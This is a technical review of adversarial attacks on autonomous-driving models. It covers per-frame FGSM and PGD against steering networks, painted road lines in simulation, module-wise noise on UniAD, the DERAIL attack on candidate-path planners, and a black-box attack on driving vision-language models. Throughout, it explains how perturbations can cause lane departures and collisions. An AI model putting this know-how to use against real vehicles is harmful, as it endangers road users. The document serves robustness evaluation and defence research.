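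Training on plain noise left a smaller error under Auto-PGD than training on FGSM examples. On classifiers, training on noise had given almost no protection against gradient-based attacks, so this result suggests a problem with the test. Chen and colleagues appear to have tested the retrained networks on stored adversarial images computed against the original network. Retraining changes the weights, so those perturbations may no longer work. The results would then measure how well the attack transfers from the old network to the new one, not resistance to a white-box attack. This could also explain the contrast with Deng and colleagues, whose attacks still had high success rates after retraining, which suggests that they computed new perturbations against each retrained model.

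Randomly changing the attacked images left almost the same error whichever attack had been used, so the changes seem to have removed most of the attack's effect and added an error of their own. That error was much larger at long range. For vehicles 60 to 80 metres away, the estimated distance was 21 to 24 metres too short, even when the attack was only noise.

The diffusion model, which generates a cleaned-up version of the image, reduced the error under Auto-PGD to about 5 metres. On stop signs, it raised mAP50 under FGSM from 72.7% to 97.8%. However, it took one to two seconds per image, which is too slow for driving.

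Chen and colleagues warn that training on a mixture of attacks harms long-range estimates, because the error reached −43.04 metres between 60 and 80 metres in the test with noise. In the same range, the errors under the three other attacks were all below 1.5 metres. The one large value is weak evidence of general harm, since it could be a misprint or a failure specific to noise.

### Comparing one step with many fairly

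For numeric outputs, the iterative attack caused larger average errors than FGSM in all three studies that ran both, but the margin varied widely.

| Output | One step | Many steps | Ratio | Same loss and budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, ResNet32, ε = 0.01 | 27° | 125° | 4.7 | same stated ε, other settings missing |
| Distance, openpilot, under 20 m | 18.3 m | 34.5 m | 1.9 | not reported |
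| Speed, CILRS | 10.8 km/h | 21.9 km/h | 2.0 | yes |
| Steering, CILRS | 1.0° | 22.2° | 22 | yes, but with two goals at once |

The evidence supports using an iterative attack to look for the worst error, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for how much FGSM misses. The stop-sign results also show that the loss must match the failure the evaluator wants to find.

A fair comparison would use the same trained model, images, loss, direction of attack, norm, ε, pixel scale and clipping for both methods. It would attack each output separately in both directions before combining them. Random noise that changes every pixel value by exactly ε would serve as a control, since a gradient-based attack that isn't clearly more effective than this noise is probably faulty.

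Evaluators can check their software by running PGD from the clean image with one step of size ε, which must produce the same image as FGSM. They should then increase the number of steps until the model's error stops growing, and repeat the test at several values of ε, including zero. Reporting the full range of deviations would let readers apply their own thresholds.

Evaluators also need to compare the attacks at equal computation. To match a 20-step PGD run, an evaluator could give FGSM twenty random starts and keep the model's worst result for each image. This would show how much of PGD's advantage comes from following the gradient over successive steps and how much comes from having more attempts.

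*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) logs ε, the step size, the number of steps, the use of a random start and the processing time for its PGD attacks. All of these are easy to record. If Nadella and colleagues had reported the first four, readers could have narrowed down why a 300-fold larger budget barely changed their result.

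## Attacks while the car is moving

In a moving car, a steering error changes the camera's next view, and the model reacts to that view. The attacker also has far less time for each frame and no record of what a human driver would have done.

### From one bad frame to a wrong path

A single wrong steering command hardly moves a car. If the front wheels are off by a small angle φ, in radians, the sideways displacement after t seconds is roughly

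½ · (φ / L) · (v · t)²

where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles. At 10 metres per second and with L = 2.7 metres, an error of 3 degrees that lasts for one frame of 0.05 seconds displaces the car by 2.4 millimetres. It also leaves the car pointing about half a degree off course, so the car drifts by another 10 centimetres each second until the model corrects it. If the same error lasts for twenty frames, the displacement is 400 times as large, almost a metre. That takes a car 1.8 metres wide over the edge of a lane 3.5 metres wide. Errors that switch sides from frame to frame mostly cancel.

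This calculation ignores the model's own corrections. Bojarski and colleagues trained DAVE-2 on shifted images so that it would return to the lane centre. Suppose a model steers back by 4 degrees for every metre the car is off-centre. A steady push of 3 degrees then moves the car only 0.75 metres, because at that distance the correction cancels the push. The correction would cancel a 12-degree push only at 3 metres off-centre, and by then the car has left its lane. Success rates from recorded images don't account for this correction.

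A per-frame attack also has to compute each perturbation before the next frame arrives, which allows 50 milliseconds at 20 frames per second and 33 milliseconds at 30. FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass in that time, and ten-step PGD needs ten of each. With no driver's label available, the attack can raise or lower the model's output.

### FGSM on a live camera feed

Wu and Ruan (2021, revised 2023) ran such an attack on copies of DAVE-2. They collected 32,000 images of human driving in two simulators and with a small wheeled robot, and trained one model for each setting. All three were vulnerable. The published measurements come from the Udacity simulator, where the steering output ranged from −1 to 1 on unattacked images.

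The attack applies FGSM to the steering output on each frame. It processed 20 to 30 frames per second on a laptop processor and 600 to 700 on a graphics card, so FGSM is fast enough to attack a network of this size while the car is moving. As a control, the team randomly added ε to each pixel value or subtracted it. They also tested a universal perturbation computed in advance. The table gives the mean absolute change in the steering output over 800 attacks.

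| ε | Random signs | Universal perturbation | FGSM on each frame | FGSM divided by random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.037 | 0.145 | about 720 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.111 | 0.478 | 239 |
| 2 | 0.0048 | 0.129 | 0.733 | 153 |
| 4 | 0.0150 | 0.113 | 1.490 | 99 |
| 8 | 0.0278 | 0.128 | 2.447 | 88 |

Towards Data Science gives the steering limit for this simulator as 25 degrees. If one unit equals that limit, FGSM at ε = 1 turned the wheels by about 12 degrees, the universal perturbation by 2.8 and random signs by 0.05. Under FGSM the car drove off the road within several seconds, while the universal perturbation made it hard to control in sharp corners. Both outcomes fit the example above, in which the model can correct for a push of 3 degrees but not one of 12. Sharp corners may leave less room for correction because the model already needs much of its steering range there.

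The ratio of 239 roughly fits the square-root argument for FGSM. The model has 160 × 320 × 3 = 153,600 input values, so the expected ratio is about 392 if they all have equal influence and lower if they don't.

But a linear model would give the same ratio at every ε, and the measured ratio falls from about 720 to 88. When ε increased tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, the deviation under FGSM grew only 3.3 times, while the deviation under random signs grew tenfold, as it would in a linear model. FGSM evidently becomes less accurate as its single step gets longer. PGD might have found larger deviations at the same ε, but Wu and Ruan didn't run it on individual frames.

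The ratio at ε = 0.1 is too high for a linear model. The mean absolute effect of random signs is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so the highest possible ratio is 392/0.8, or about 490. Rounding can't explain the excess, because even a random effect of 0.00025 would give a ratio of 579. One possible reason is that the two attacks were applied to different frames. A car under FGSM soon moves into positions that are rare in the training data, and the model may be more sensitive there.

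The stated size limit doesn't match the attack. Wu and Ruan require the L2 norm of the perturbation to stay below 0.03, which they equate with 8/255. But changing each of 153,600 values by one brightness step out of 255 gives an L2 norm of 1.54, about 50 times that limit. They probably meant an L∞ budget on a scale from 0 to 255, since 8/255 is a common limit on the change to a single pixel value and the largest ε in the table is 8. If so, ε = 1 is the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

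At ε = 4 and 8, the mean deviation under FGSM is larger than 1, so the output often leaves the range of real steering commands, and the excess would not affect the car's path. Wu and Ruan describe the car's behaviour and show it on video, but they don't count lane departures or crashes.

### One pattern for the whole drive

The universal perturbation η starts at zero, and the attacker picks a direction, left or right. The algorithm then goes through the frames of a recorded drive:

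1. Run the model on the frame with η added. If the output already has the desired sign, go on to the next frame.
2. Otherwise, take gradient steps on this frame until the sign flips. The L2 length of each step is at most 4.
3. Add a small fraction of that change, 1/2,000, to η.
4. Clip η so that no entry exceeds ε.

Wu and Ruan repeated this for 500 passes through the recording. Adding larger fractions made η grow faster at first, but its effect became erratic and shrank after about 100 steps.

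At ε = 1, the universal perturbation had about a quarter of the effect of per-frame FGSM and 55 times that of random signs. Its effect stopped growing above ε = 2. Wu and Ruan attribute this to poor generalisation, meaning that a stronger pattern raises the output on some frames and lowers it on others.

The algorithm may be another reason. It skips every frame whose output already has the desired sign, however small that output is. On a nearly straight road, a small change in the output is enough to flip its sign, and the algorithm then stops trying to increase the change. The effect was smaller at ε = 4 than at ε = 2, although the larger limit allows every pattern that the smaller one does, so the search at ε = 4 must have missed better patterns. If the final perturbation was well below the limit of 8, skipping frames would be the more likely cause, but the paper doesn't give the perturbation's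 size.

### Lines painted on a simulated road

An attacker who can't alter the camera image directly can mark the road instead. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), Boloor, Garimella and colleagues drew black lines, which human drivers would take for skid marks, on the road in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their main target was a network trained to imitate human driving. It takes a camera image, the car's speed and a route command, and outputs steering, throttle and brake.

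The attack uses no gradients, because the score depends on a whole simulated drive and the team could not differentiate through the simulator. Each drive took 20 to 40 seconds to simulate, and a full grid search over two independent lines would have needed 12,960 drives. The team instead used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores of the patterns tried so far and tests the pattern with the highest expected improvement. They tested 400 random patterns first, then 600 selected by this method.

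Boloor and colleagues compared three scores that the search could maximise. The table shows the share of 600 simulated drives in which the car entered the opposite lane, and the last column shows the share in which it hit something.

| Score | Left turn, wrong lane | Straight road, wrong lane | Right turn, wrong lane | Right turn, collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 81.8% | 1.0% | 24.5% | 9.5% |
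| Distance from the normal path | 35.4% | 76.2% | 40.2% | 24.0% |
| Absolute difference from normal steering | 99.8% | 77.3% | 100% | 95.2% |

These percentages describe the patterns selected by the search, and a good search repeatedly selects patterns that work. The percentages therefore don't measure the chance that a random line on the road would cause a crash.

The sum of steering angles did badly because the model corrects itself. On the straight road, a successful pattern made the car swerve and then steer hard the other way. The two movements largely cancelled, so the sum was too close to that of an uneventful drive to guide the search. Taking the absolute difference on each frame avoids the cancellation, but the attacker then can't choose which side of the road the car leaves. The same cancellation would affect any steering attack scored by average signed deviation over a closed-loop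 drive.

Right turns were by far the easiest to disrupt. In one example, the network steered right at 0.58 without the painted lines and left at −0.18 with them. Boloor and colleagues traced the strongest activations in one of the network's layers back to the image and found that they came from the painted lines instead of the road's centre line. The pattern resembled the network's response to a kerb in an ordinary left turn. The researchers suspect that the network responded to the lines as if they were a kerb and steered away from them into a collision.

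The team also looked for lines that would make the car take a different exit at a junction without breaking any traffic rule. This worked in up to 26% of drives when the new route was straight ahead, but in at most 1.4% when it was a left turn.

### When the computation slows the car's reactions

On a real vehicle, the time an attack takes can itself disturb the steering. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* tests several attacks on a small robot that follows a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. A ResNet-18 network predicts a target point on the road, and a controller steers towards it. Each attack ran in ten 13-second trials and was active for the last eight seconds of each.

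| Attack | Steering deviation | Change in processing time | Loss of frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – | – |
| Random noise | 0.20 | +8% | 1% |
| FGSM | 0.27 | +24% | 21% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.42 | +3,360% | 69% |
| False lane lines projected on the floor | 0.27 | −7% | −4% |
| Altered steering command | 0.72 | +2% | 0.3% |

PGD's settings cast doubt on its apparent advantage over FGSM here. The budget was ε = 1 after the usual ImageNet normalisation, which is about 57 of the 255 brightness levels and would be plainly visible. PGD's ten steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.1 from its random start, a tenth of the budget. Most of the perturbation therefore came from the random start, and the gradient contributed little. FGSM used the whole budget in the direction of the gradient.

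The delay is one possible reason for PGD's larger deviation. The robot ran PGD on every third frame, and processing took about 35 times as long as normal, so the controller often acted on an old image. The measure of deviation may also have contributed, because it compares steering during an attack with the average steering in unattacked runs. A robot that steers hard to return to its line therefore scores high. FGSM may also have overshot, because a gradient poorly predicts the effect of such a large change. To separate the delay from the other causes, an evaluator could compute PGD and discard the result, so that the robot is delayed but its input is not perturbed.

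Network delay alone can cause failures. Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a small robot that sends its camera images to a server, which detects objects and lane markings and returns driving commands. With 100 milliseconds of added delay, the robot stopped at all three stop signs on its track. With 150 milliseconds it missed all three, according to the results table, and with 250 milliseconds it also left its lane. Losing 2% or 5% of the data packets made it miss two signs. At 0.5% packet loss, it missed one sign according to the table but none according to the text.

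The same study applies FGSM and PGD only to the object detector's test images. Precision, the share of detections that are correct, fell from 0.73 to 0.38 under FGSM and to 0.22 under ten-step PGD, both at ε = 0.04. Recall, the share of objects that are detected, fell from 0.68 to 0.46 under FGSM and to 0.15 under PGD. Many steps again did more harm than one. Al Islam and El-Wakeel report no drives under either attack, so all the failures on the track came from the network problems. Their results don't show how the robot would have driven with a detector that misses most objects.

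### Complete driving systems in traffic

*AD²* tests attacks under more realistic driving conditions. It uses Transfuser and Interfuser, two systems that combine cameras with lidar (laser distance measurement), on a 1,130-metre route through dense simulated traffic. The attacks are blur, coloured interference stripes, and faint false objects that change each pixel value by at most 4 or 8 brightness steps. They affect only the cameras, need no access to the driving system's weights or gradients, and do not include FGSM or PGD.

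The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. Transfuser scored 100 without an attack. Blurring every frame reduced its score to 0.13, with 11 collisions and three red lights. Blurring every fourth frame reduced the score to 18, and blurring every eleventh frame, about twice a second, reduced it to 36. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for gradient attacks on SimLingo, an end-to-end driving model that processes images and language. Applying FGSM or PGD to one frame in ten left the car blocked on 70% of routes.

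An evaluator who looked only at steering would have missed many of these failures. With false objects of up to 8 brightness steps on every frame, Transfuser kept to its lane but had five collisions and ran a red light, scoring 5.4. Its average distance from the lane centre was 0.26 metres, compared with 0.23 without an attack.

The results for the two fainter attacks are too irregular to rank. False objects limited to 4 brightness steps gave Transfuser a score of 23.4 when they appeared on every frame and 1.1 when they appeared on every fourth. The strongest interference stopped the car almost at once when it was continuous, but left the score at 100 when it was applied on every fourth frame. Interfuser scored 74 without an attack, because it drove cautiously and ran out of time, and 100 under some of the attacks. *AD²* reports no repeated runs, and a small change in one command can alter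 the behaviour of all the traffic around the car. Differences of 20 or 30 points may therefore be due to chance, but the collapse under continuous blur is much too large for chance to explain.

### How realistic is the threat?

To use a digital attack such as FGSM or PGD, an attacker must be able to change the camera feed before it reaches the model. Most of these studies also assume white-box access, which *AD²* calls unrealistic. An attacker with that much control may not need gradients. In the robot tests, directly altering the steering command caused a larger average deviation than PGD and required almost no extra computation, though its effect varied widely between trials.

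Physical attacks need no access to the car's software, but the pattern has to work from many distances and angles, in changing light, and through a camera the attacker doesn't control. It can cover only part of the scene and, unlike a digital perturbation, can't change from frame to frame. Faint patterns are likely to get lost. When Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed their adversarial images, those with a budget of 2 brightness steps lost most of their effect relative to clean images. Physical attacks on driving models therefore mostly use visible marks that look harmless. On the robot, false lane lines from a projector caused as much deviation as FGSM did.

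Researchers still disagree about whether such attacks would endanger a complete car. According to the literature review in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of objects could still have no effect on a full system with tracking, planning and control. The same review cites Sato and colleagues (2021), who used patches on the road surface to make an automated lane-centring system leave its lane faster than a driver could react. Both results can be true, since a tracker may keep following an object through a few missed detections, while a lane-centring system has less other information to rely on when the road looks different.

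There is also little evidence from moving vehicles. Most of it comes from simulators and small robots, because attacking a real car's driving model could cause a crash. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes FGSM and PGD tests on a full-size test vehicle, but for safety the attacked model didn't control the vehicle.

FGSM and PGD may therefore be less of a threat to today's cars than the steering figures suggest. They are more useful to engineers, who have full access to the model and can use them as worst-case tests. A fault found this way may also be triggered by accident. Boloor and colleagues chose their black lines partly because skid marks and construction markings on real roads look much the same.

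Attacking each frame separately still doesn't find the worst case for a whole drive. FGSM pushes the steering as far as it can at every moment, but a smaller push at the entrance to a corner may do more harm than a large one on a straight. To find the most harmful sequence, the attack must account for how each steering command changes later images. That requires either a simulator that supplies gradients of the car's motion and the camera view, or a search over complete drives like the one Boloor and colleagues used.

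## Driving models that plan a whole path

DAVE-2 turns one camera frame into one steering command. Newer end-to-end driving models take images from several cameras and output a plan, usually the positions the car should pass through over the next few seconds. Separate software then turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

UniAD, a research model from 2023, works in stages. It tracks other road users, maps the lanes, predicts how everyone will move and which areas will be occupied, and then plans the car's own path. The stages pass on learned features (lists of numbers) instead of finished answers, so an attacker can compute gradients from the plan back to the pixels.

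The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes planners that compute a path directly from those that choose among candidate paths or produce a path with a generative model. For an attacker, a planner that computes the path directly is like a steering network with more outputs. A planner that selects the highest-scoring candidate is more like a classifier with thousands of classes, so it has decision boundaries, which steering networks lack.

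### Why the loss matters again

With a single steering angle, an FGSM attack has only two possible results, left or right, whatever the loss. A path of six positions has twelve coordinates, and the loss gradient is a weighted sum of their gradients:

∇xJ = Σⱼ (∂J/∂τⱼ) · ∇τⱼ

where τⱼ is the jth coordinate of the path. The loss sets the weights, and changing the weights can reverse the sign for some pixels and not for others.

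Take an image of three pixels and a plan with two outputs, both in metres. The forward distance has the gradient (3, −1, 2) and the sideways position has the gradient (−1, 2, 1). With an L∞ budget of 0.1, one FGSM step gives these results:

| What the attack maximises | Perturbation | Forward change | Sideways change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward distance | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 m | −0.2 m |
| Sideways position | (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | −0.2 m | 0.4 m |
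| Sum of the two | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.4 m | 0.2 m |

None of these perturbations is the reverse of another, and which one is most dangerous depends on the scene. One could make the car hit a vehicle braking ahead, and another could make it hit a cyclist alongside.

The simplest objective is distance from the original path, but it doesn't measure whether the new path is dangerous. If the original path is the model's plan for the clean image, the squared distance also has zero gradient there, as in steering.

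A collision or road departure is a yes-or-no event with no gradient to follow, so an attacker who wants to cause one needs a smooth substitute objective, such as the distance travelled forward. An attack can also target a single stage of the driving system. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) tries to make the map stage add or remove road boundaries, then tests how a path planner responds to the faulty map.

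### Noise between the stages

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, added noise to UniAD's camera images and to the internal features that describe tracked road users, the map, the predicted motion of others and the car's own intentions. The noise starts at random values, and the attack updates all of it together in ten PGD-style steps. The loss adds up the errors of all the stages and subtracts a penalty for the size of the noise.

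The team tested the attack on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, with an image budget of 8, presumably out of 255. They compared it with two image-only attacks adapted from the steering attacks of Wu and Ruan. Planning error is the average distance from the human driver's path over three seconds, and recall is for the tracking stage.

| Attack on UniAD | Recall | Planning error | Collision rate |
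|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 1.09 m | 0.32% |
| One perturbation for all images | 9.5% | 1.31 m | 0.45% |
| Separate perturbation for each image | 5.1% | 2.90 m | 2.27% |
| Module-wise noise | 5.1% | 5.37 m | 4.33% |

The universal perturbation made UniAD miss most of the road users it normally finds, but the planning error rose by only 22 centimetres, possibly because a plan that continues the car's current motion is close to what the driver did in most recorded frames. An evaluator who measured only the tracking stage would greatly overestimate the effect on the plan.

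Module-wise noise caused nearly twice the planning error that the per-image attack did, but the comparison is uneven. The module-wise attack can also change internal features, which the other attacks can't, and Wang and colleagues state no separate limit for that noise. It may also use a better loss. Testing the combined loss with noise on the images alone would have separated the effect of the loss from that of the internal noise.

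This attack requires write access to the planner's internal features, so it is more useful for testing and training than as a model of a real threat.

### Training every stage at once

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of noise in a defence called MA2T. During training, MA2T adds adversarial noise before each stage, guided by the model's overall loss instead of each stage's separate loss. The inner maximum in the min-max formulation of adversarial training therefore covers internal noise as well as pixel changes. MA2T also adjusts the weight of each stage's loss as training proceeds, because the stages have different goals and one could otherwise dominate.

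The team trained UniAD and VAD, a planner that represents the scene as vectors, and reported improvements of 5% to 10% over other training methods. The tests included white-box attacks, transfer attacks and attacks adapted to the defence, with five restarts. The team also ran closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator, but the paper gives different scores for VAD on these tests in its text and its results table. The printed budgets for the L1 and L2 attacks look swapped.

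After training, VAD's planning error was lower under some attacks than on clean images. Classifiers trained with FGSM showed a similar pattern when they learned to infer labels from the perturbations. The explanation here may be simpler, since an attack that maximises the sum of several losses may raise the tracking or mapping loss but happen to improve the plan. Attacking the planning loss alone, with more steps, would help show whether the low error reflects real robustness.

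### Candidates with nearly equal scores

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) studied planners that choose from a fixed set of candidate paths. A neural network turns the camera images into features, and one or more small networks, called scoring heads, use those features to score every candidate. The planner returns the highest-scoring path, with no separate geometric check for obstacles or road edges.

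Suppose a planner picks the highest-scoring path, and "brake behind the car ahead" scores 5.0 while "keep going" scores 4.8. A perturbation that lowers the first score by 0.11 and raises the second by 0.11 makes the planner keep going. This small internal change replaces the whole path, whereas in a network that computes its path directly, it would usually move the path only slightly. A change too small to close the 0.2 gap has no effect on the planner's path.

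If a perturbation of size ε can change any score by at most Lε, it can't reverse the order of two candidates whose scores differ by more than 2Lε. Bouzidi and colleagues also claim, as a theorem, that making 2Lε exceed the difference is enough to reverse the order. Their proof doesn't show this, because L only limits how far a score can move, and the attacker may be unable to move it that far. The main evidence that these differences are small in practice is that the attack succeeds.

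Picking the highest score is a sudden switch, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attack replaces the selected path with an average of all candidates:

τ̂ = p₁τ₁ + p₂τ₂ + … + p_Vτ_V

where τᵥ is candidate path v and the weight pᵥ, computed with the softmax function, grows with its score. This average can mislead an attacker. If one candidate passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, their average may run straight through it, although neither candidate does. Bouzidi and colleagues avoid counting such false successes by evaluating the path the planner actually selects. The average also becomes almost flat when one candidate has nearly all the weight, which could cause the same gradient masking as very large logits do in a classifier.

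### DERAIL and standard PGD

Their attack, DERAIL, uses PGD to maximise a weighted sum of three terms:

- forward aggression, which rewards distance travelled ahead and penalises sideways movement;
- boundary push, which rewards sideways distance, especially at its largest point;
- sudden braking, which rewards short distances between successive positions and abrupt changes in those distances.

None of these terms needs the human driver's path, but they partly conflict. The first and third reward different speeds, and the first and second reward different sideways movements. Boundary push also rewards sideways distance on either side, so testing both directions would take separate left and right attacks, as with steering.

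The team tested four planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates the car following a plan made from recorded images. DiffusionDrive refines 20 standard paths by removing noise in two diffusion steps, then scores the results. GTRS-DP chooses from 4,096 paths using a score learned from human driving. GTRS-Aug chooses from 8,192 paths and GTRS-Dense from 16,384, and both add scores for predicted collisions, road departures and other risks.

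All the attacks changed only the front camera's images, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 20 steps of size 2/255. Standard PGD maximised the planner's training loss. The encoder attack pushed the image features away from their clean values, and DP-Attacker, designed for robot controllers, maximised the training loss with the network in training mode. The table gives the share of scenes in which the car caused a collision.

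| Planner | No attack | Standard PGD | Encoder attack | DP-Attacker | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 21.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 29.8% | 16.0% | 17.9% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 30.7% | 11.2% | 30.8% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 8.0% | 5.7% | 7.5% | 25.8% |

Standard PGD is the fairest comparison for DERAIL, because it also started at the clean image and used the same budget, steps and network mode. DERAIL caused between 1.5 and 4.2 times as many collisions as standard PGD. DP-Attacker used a random start and a different network mode, although Bouzidi and colleagues describe it as differing from DERAIL only in its objective.

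DERAIL lowered the overall driving score by 40% to 80%, compared with 16% to 46% for standard PGD. This score drops to zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road. Some advantage is expected because DERAIL's terms were designed around the same benchmark. DERAIL wasn't more effective on every measure, since GTRS-Dense left the road in 10.5% of scenes under DERAIL and 10.7% under standard PGD.

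The gradients support the view that the objective matters. The team built a separate collision loss and measured how closely the direction of each attack's gradient matched that of the collision loss's gradient, on a scale from −1 to 1. DERAIL averaged 0.35 and 0.50 on two recorded drives, while DP-Attacker stayed close to zero.

The reported success rate of 100% on every planner means much less, because any drop in the driving score counts as a success. By this standard, the encoder attack succeeded 44% of the time on DiffusionDrive, although the average score rose slightly. In one patch test, a random pattern had a 100% success rate on GTRS-Aug but lowered the score by only 0.01%. The conclusion of *Off the Rails* also gives collision rates of up to 60.4%, but 60.4% is the rate at which GTRS-DP left the road.

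GTRS-Dense looks the most robust, but the attack on it may have been weaker. According to the appendix, the averaged path for the GTRS planners uses only the imitation scores, while GTRS-Dense and GTRS-Aug also use their risk scores to select a path. The gradients would then not reflect part of the selection rule. An attacker could instead take one dangerous candidate, maximise its full score minus the selected candidate's, and repeat this for each of the most promising dangerous candidates, as the multi-targeted attack does for classes.

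The three terms may also need different weights. In a smaller test that removed the loss terms one at a time, removing the braking term raised the collision rate on three of the four planners, for example from 48.7% to 57.0% on GTRS-Dense.

Bouzidi and colleagues also pasted an optimised patch onto the nearest vehicle in the images. The patch raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%, but it raised GTRS-DP's only from 9.3% to 10.7%. They optimised one patch for each drive and tested it on the same drive, so the results don't show how well a printed patch would work on a new road.

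As a defence, they suggest adding a geometric safety check that doesn't rely on a learned score. The check would need obstacle positions, and if those came from the attacked camera images, the attack might fool it too.

### Driving models that use language

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. Driving versions answer questions about the scene or convert their output into positions for the car to follow. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked such models without using their gradients.

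Their attack, CAD, computes its perturbation on CLIP, a public model that places images and text in a shared feature space. GPT-4o first writes a false description that would justify a driving error, such as a green light where the real light is red. The attack then takes 160 gradient steps with momentum to do three things:

- bring the image's features closer to those of the false description;
- reverse CLIP's judgement of whether the scene is safe;
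- make the image's features less similar to those of the clean image.

The third goal alone has a gradient of zero at the clean image, but the other two give the search a direction.

The table compares CAD with transferred FGSM and PGD. Dolphins and DriveLM answered questions about recorded scenes, so their scores are open-loop. LMDrive drove in the CARLA simulator, where the attack perturbed the camera images only once every 50 frames.

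| Attack, L∞ budget 0.1 | Dolphins | DriveLM | LMDrive (closed loop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 53.6 | 49.3 |
| FGSM | 44.5 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| PGD | 41.5 | 49.2 | 47.5 |
| CAD | 34.7 | 46.3 | 40.0 |

CAD lowered all three scores the most, but a budget of 0.1 is about 25 brightness steps, three times DERAIL's budget. Wang and colleagues don't compare CAD with random noise of that size. The answer scores are also erratic, since FGSM raised Dolphins' score on weather questions from 51 to 72. The closed-loop difference between FGSM and PGD is too small to interpret, because FGSM's result varied by about 3.7 points over three runs.

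The team also put printed patches on a stop sign and an obstacle vehicle, and had two small robot cars controlled by language models drive past them. The cars completed 13 of 18 runs without the patches and 2 of 18 with them. The team did not test an ordinary printed pattern, so the patches may have worked partly by covering the sign.

Standard PGD did better in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026), which measures success by the captions that models write for driving videos. Transferred PGD succeeded 36% to 47% of the time, while the paper's own attack reached 84.2% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A wrong caption doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong manoeuvre, so these rates can't be compared with collision rates.

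### Which steering results carry over?

More steps still strengthen attacks on planners. On GTRS-Aug, DERAIL's collision rate rose from 31.7% with 5 steps to 60.8% with 50, so the 20-step results in the main comparison understate what the attack can do. The rate stopped rising between perturbation limits of 16/255 and 32/255, but this may be because the search was too restricted. The step size stayed at 2/255, so 20 steps could move a pixel by at most 40/255, barely more than the larger limit.

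Universal perturbations are also effective. On GTRS-DP, one fixed perturbation lowered the driving score by 75.6%, compared with 73.8% for perturbations computed separately for each frame. The per-frame search must therefore have missed more effective perturbations, some of which random restarts might have found.

Perturbations transfer poorly between planners, as they did between steering models. Universal perturbations computed on one GTRS planner lowered that planner's score by 0.29 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the scores of the other GTRS planners by at most 0.09. Perturbations transferred between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners had almost no effect. Bouzidi and colleagues didn't compute perturbations on several planners at once, although such perturbations might have transferred better.

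They also didn't run FGSM, so their results don't show how much a single-step attack would miss on planners that choose from candidate paths. The effect on a moving car is uncertain because NAVSIM tests each plan without giving the planner new camera images, so the planner can't correct a bad choice and the attacker can't follow up with another attack.
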